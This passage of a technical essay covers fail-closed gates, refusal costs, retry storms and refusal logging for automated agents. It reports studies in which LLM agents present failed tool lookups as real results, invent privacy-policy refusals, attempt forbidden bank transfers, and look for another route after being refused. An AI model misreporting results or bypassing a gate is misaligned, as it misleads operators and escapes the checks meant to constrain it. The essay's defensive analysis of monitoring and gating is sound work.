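Stopping is sometimes the better choice. On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began its default response of pulling over. The car dragged her about 6 metres. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down.

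Pulling over is meant to keep a damaged car from blocking traffic, the problem Waymo's cars caused two years later. But pulling over is itself an action, so the car must first check that it is safe to do. The Cruise car had no reliable information about what was underneath it, so it should have stayed where it was and called for help. Similarly, if the safe state for a vessel involves opening a drain, the controller must first check that the drain leads to an empty tank.

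### When to refuse

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice between failing open and failing closed as a trade-off between security and reliability. A designer can estimate the better choice from three quantities:

- p is the share of requests that the gate should refuse, among those that arrive while it can't check them.
- W is the cost of carrying out one wrong action.
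- M is the cost of missing or delaying one legitimate action.

Failing open costs pW per request on average, and failing closed costs (1 − p)M. Refusing is therefore cheaper when:

pW > (1 − p)M, or equivalently p > M / (M + W)

Suppose the pump's permission server is down while 1,000 requests arrive, and 10 of them are for batches that a chemist has closed. Delaying a legitimate dose costs $20, and a wrong dose ruins a batch worth $5,000. Failing closed delays 990 legitimate doses and costs $19,800. Failing open allows 10 wrong doses and costs $50,000. Refusing costs less when p, the share of requests that are wrong, is above 20/5,020, or about 0.4%. Here p is 1%, so the gate should refuse.

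The gate may also have a copy of the permission list from an hour earlier. Suppose the old list still catches 8 of the 10 forbidden requests, because the chemist closed the other two batches within the hour, and wrongly refuses 5 legitimate ones for batches opened since then. It then costs 2 × $5,000 + 5 × $20, or $10,100, which is the cheapest of the three. The result depends heavily on the cost of a wrong dose:

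| Cost of one wrong dose | Fail closed | Fail open | Use the old list | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $19,800 | $50 | $110 | Fail open |
| $5,000 | $19,800 | $50,000 | $10,100 | Use the old list |
| $500,000 | $19,800 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,100 | Fail closed |

With these assumptions, failing open is cheapest when a wrong dose costs less than $12.50, failing closed is cheapest when it costs more than $9,850, and using the old list is cheapest in between. This wide middle range helps explain why Cloudflare tries the old file first.

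The hardest quantity to estimate is p, because it may rise when the check fails. If attackers know that a gate fails open, they can disable the permission server and then send their requests. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests are forbidden instead of 10, and the old list still catches 80% of the forbidden ones. At $5,000 per wrong dose, using the old list costs about $100,000, while failing closed costs $18,000. An operator who uses the everyday value of p will therefore fail open too often.

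A missed action may also do more harm the longer an outage lasts. A dose that is an hour late may cost $20, but one that is a day late may ruin the batch. So the gate could use the old list for the first hour, refuse after that, and call a chemist before the delay does serious damage. If a wrong action could kill somebody, comparing average losses is a poor guide, and the gate should refuse unless refusing is also dangerous.

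### How agents interpret missing results

In the formal model, a refusal leaves the state unchanged. But the agent that sent the request still has to decide what to do next, and it may not detect that anything went wrong.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested this with 12 simulated business tools, such as a medical record lookup. Each tool reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a record with almost everything missing. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3) each faced 120 such failures. Of the 396 usable answers, 43.2% acknowledged a technical problem and 56.6% presented the faulty reply as a real result, for example by telling the user that no profile data was available.

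Singh calls this fabrication, which is too harsh for some of the answers. Many working databases return an empty list when there are no matching records, so an agent that receives an empty list and reports "no records" may be following the usual convention. The stronger evidence for fabrication is that the models also did this when the tool returned an error code. Newer models may do better than these old ones, but no model can reliably distinguish a failed lookup from a lack of matching records if the tool returns the same reply for both.

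The tool should therefore make the difference explicit. For the pump's batch records, it could return "no entries", "refused by a rule", "permission could not be checked" or "database failed". An agent that gets "no entries" because the database is down may conclude that vessel 7 is empty and order a full dose.

Singh then added an instruction to prioritise privacy and security. Answers that blamed a non-existent policy rose from 1 in 396 to 15 in 380, and nine of the 15 involved medical records. The rate is still low, but these answers are particularly misleading because an operator who sees a plausible privacy refusal has no reason to look for a broken database. Staff should take the reason for a refusal from the gate's records, not from the agent's explanation.

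### Attempts that the gate stops

A gate that works well can also hide how often an agent tries to break the rules. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open models in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. On tasks that required arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases with blocking and completed one in 41% of cases without it.

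The 41% and 82% figures come from different conditions, so they don't show that the gate stopped half of the attempts. The bank didn't block anything in the version that produced the 41%, so the difference must have another cause, which the paper doesn't establish. In the version with blocking, the model attempted violations 82% of the time, but the laboratory would have recorded none if it had counted only completed transfers.

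Agents have also responded to a refusal by trying to get the same result another way, so an operator should look at both the refusal and what the agent does next.

### Refusing with an explanation

A refusal can help an honest agent correct its request. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. If the guard finds a problem, such as a missing customer number, it explains the problem and lets the agent try again. After two failed retries, it blocks the call and alerts a person.

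The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 580 office tasks with and without the guard:

| Result without the guard | Tasks | Result with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 151 | 30 now succeeded |
| Succeeded | 429 | 2 now failed |

The guard improved the overall success rate from 74% to 79%. Chance alone probably can't explain this, because only two successes became failures, and random variation between runs should have caused far more. Adding safety instructions to the prompt instead raised the same model's score by only 0.4 points.

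Whether the guard is worth using depends on the same comparison. It recovered 30 tasks and wrongly blocked 2, so it breaks even if a wrongly blocked task does 15 times as much harm as a recovered task does good, before counting the guard's running costs and delay. That leaves a comfortable margin for routine office work.

The test's independence is a bigger concern. Naik and several colleagues work for Vectara, which sells software for building agents. They used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the tasks, run the guard and score the results. If that model gets a task's requirements wrong, the guard may push the agent toward the same mistake and the scorer may approve it. In the researchers' check, the scorer matched human judgements in 56 of 60 cases, which is reassuring but leaves room for error in a result based on 30 recovered tasks.

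The pump's gate should limit its explanations to what the sender could read in the published schema, such as the need for a unit, because details about the vessels would also help someone probing the gate.

### Retry storms

When a gate refuses because it is overloaded, every retry adds to the load. Suppose an agent makes up to three attempts to get permission for a dose, its harness makes three for each of the agent's attempts, and a software library makes three for each of the harness's. That dose can then produce 27 requests, and a thousand agents can send 27,000 requests to a permission server that was already overloaded by 1,000.

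Recovery is risky because all the waiting users and programs try again at once. In Google's outage, the surge came from its own programs restarting. At Cloudflare, traffic had largely recovered by 14:30, but a backlog of logins and retries then made the customer dashboard less available for another 50 minutes. Agents can similarly get stuck repeating steps. Singh excluded 84 runs, 66 of them because the agent reached the limit on repeated steps. Llama models accounted for 81 of the 84.

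The standard remedy is exponential backoff with random delays. After the first failure, the harness waits a random time of up to 1 second, then up to 2, 4, 8 and so on, to a fixed maximum. Doubling the limit reduces the load while the server is down, and the random delays spread out retries from harnesses that failed at the same moment. Only one layer should retry, and it should stop after a set number of attempts.

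The gate can prevent many retries by indicating whether the refusal is final. Repeating the same request is pointless if a rule forbids the dose, but a later attempt may succeed if the gate couldn't reach the permission server.

The gate should store only final refusals under their idempotency keys. If it stored a temporary one, every retry with that key would get the old refusal, even after the server recovered. Because a temporary refusal leaves the key open, a delayed copy of the request for vessel 7 could still succeed. The agent must therefore cancel that request before it uses vessel 8, or both vessels could be filled.

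### Keeping refusals cheap without hiding them

Refusing by default is tolerable only if an ordinary refusal causes little disruption. If the laboratory disables an agent after three refused requests, or calls a chemist for each one, its staff will soon widen the permissions to avoid the nuisance. An agent that isn't sure whether a dose is allowed should be able to ask and be refused without penalty.

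But if nobody records refusals, several problems can go unnoticed. Fifty refused requests for fifty different vessels may come from an intruder looking for one that works. A sudden run of refusals may come from a blank policy, as happened at Google. Even a single refusal may mean that a batch didn't get its reagent.

The laboratory can satisfy both sides by recording every refusal but alerting people only to patterns. Each record should contain the time, sender, requested action, rule, version of the rules, and whether the gate applied the rule or couldn't check it. Failed checks should have their own alarm, because twenty in a minute probably mean that the gate is broken, whereas twenty rule-based refusals a day may be normal. The laboratory could also keep a separate daily list of refused requests that no later request replaced, which would show what work was lost.

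Some Internet-Drafts propose common formats for refusal records. They are individual proposals, which anyone can submit, not standards. A laboratory can borrow their ideas, but other companies' software may not support the formats.

Sending refusals to people for approval has a different limit. If a chemist sees 200 requests a day and only two are wrong, approving them all unread is right 99% of the time, and the chemist will probably learn to do that, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press P. The gate should therefore ask only when the chemist has information it lacks, such as whether a batch can tolerate a late dose. Requests that get no answer should stay refused, so that a long queue doesn't lead to automatic approval.

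### When the gate can't write its log

*Faramesh* denies a request if it can't produce a valid record of its decision. This prevents the pump from giving a permitted dose that nobody can trace, but it also means that a log failure stops the pump. An attacker who can't get a dose approved could send millions of bad requests until the logged refusals fill the disk, and the gate would then refuse everyone.

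To reduce this risk, the gate can reserve separate disk space for permitted actions, limit how many requests each sender may make, and record identical refusals as one entry with a count. Detailed records also use computing power. During the November outage, Cloudflare's debugging systems used so much of it that they slowed the traffic still getting through.

If the gate can't record a refusal, it should still refuse. Allowing the action would be worse, and a missing record does no immediate harm. The gate should keep a count in memory and write it to the log later, though a crash would erase the count. A separate monitor should raise an alarm if new entries stop appearing in the log, because a gate that has stopped recording refusals looks the same as one with none to record.

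Monitoring must not depend on the system it monitors. Google posted its first public report about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. For the pump, a small device with its own power supply and phone connection would be enough.

Some actions should go ahead without a record. If vessel 7 is overheating and the disk is full, the temperature switch should open the cooling valve immediately, and the chemist can write down the time by hand.
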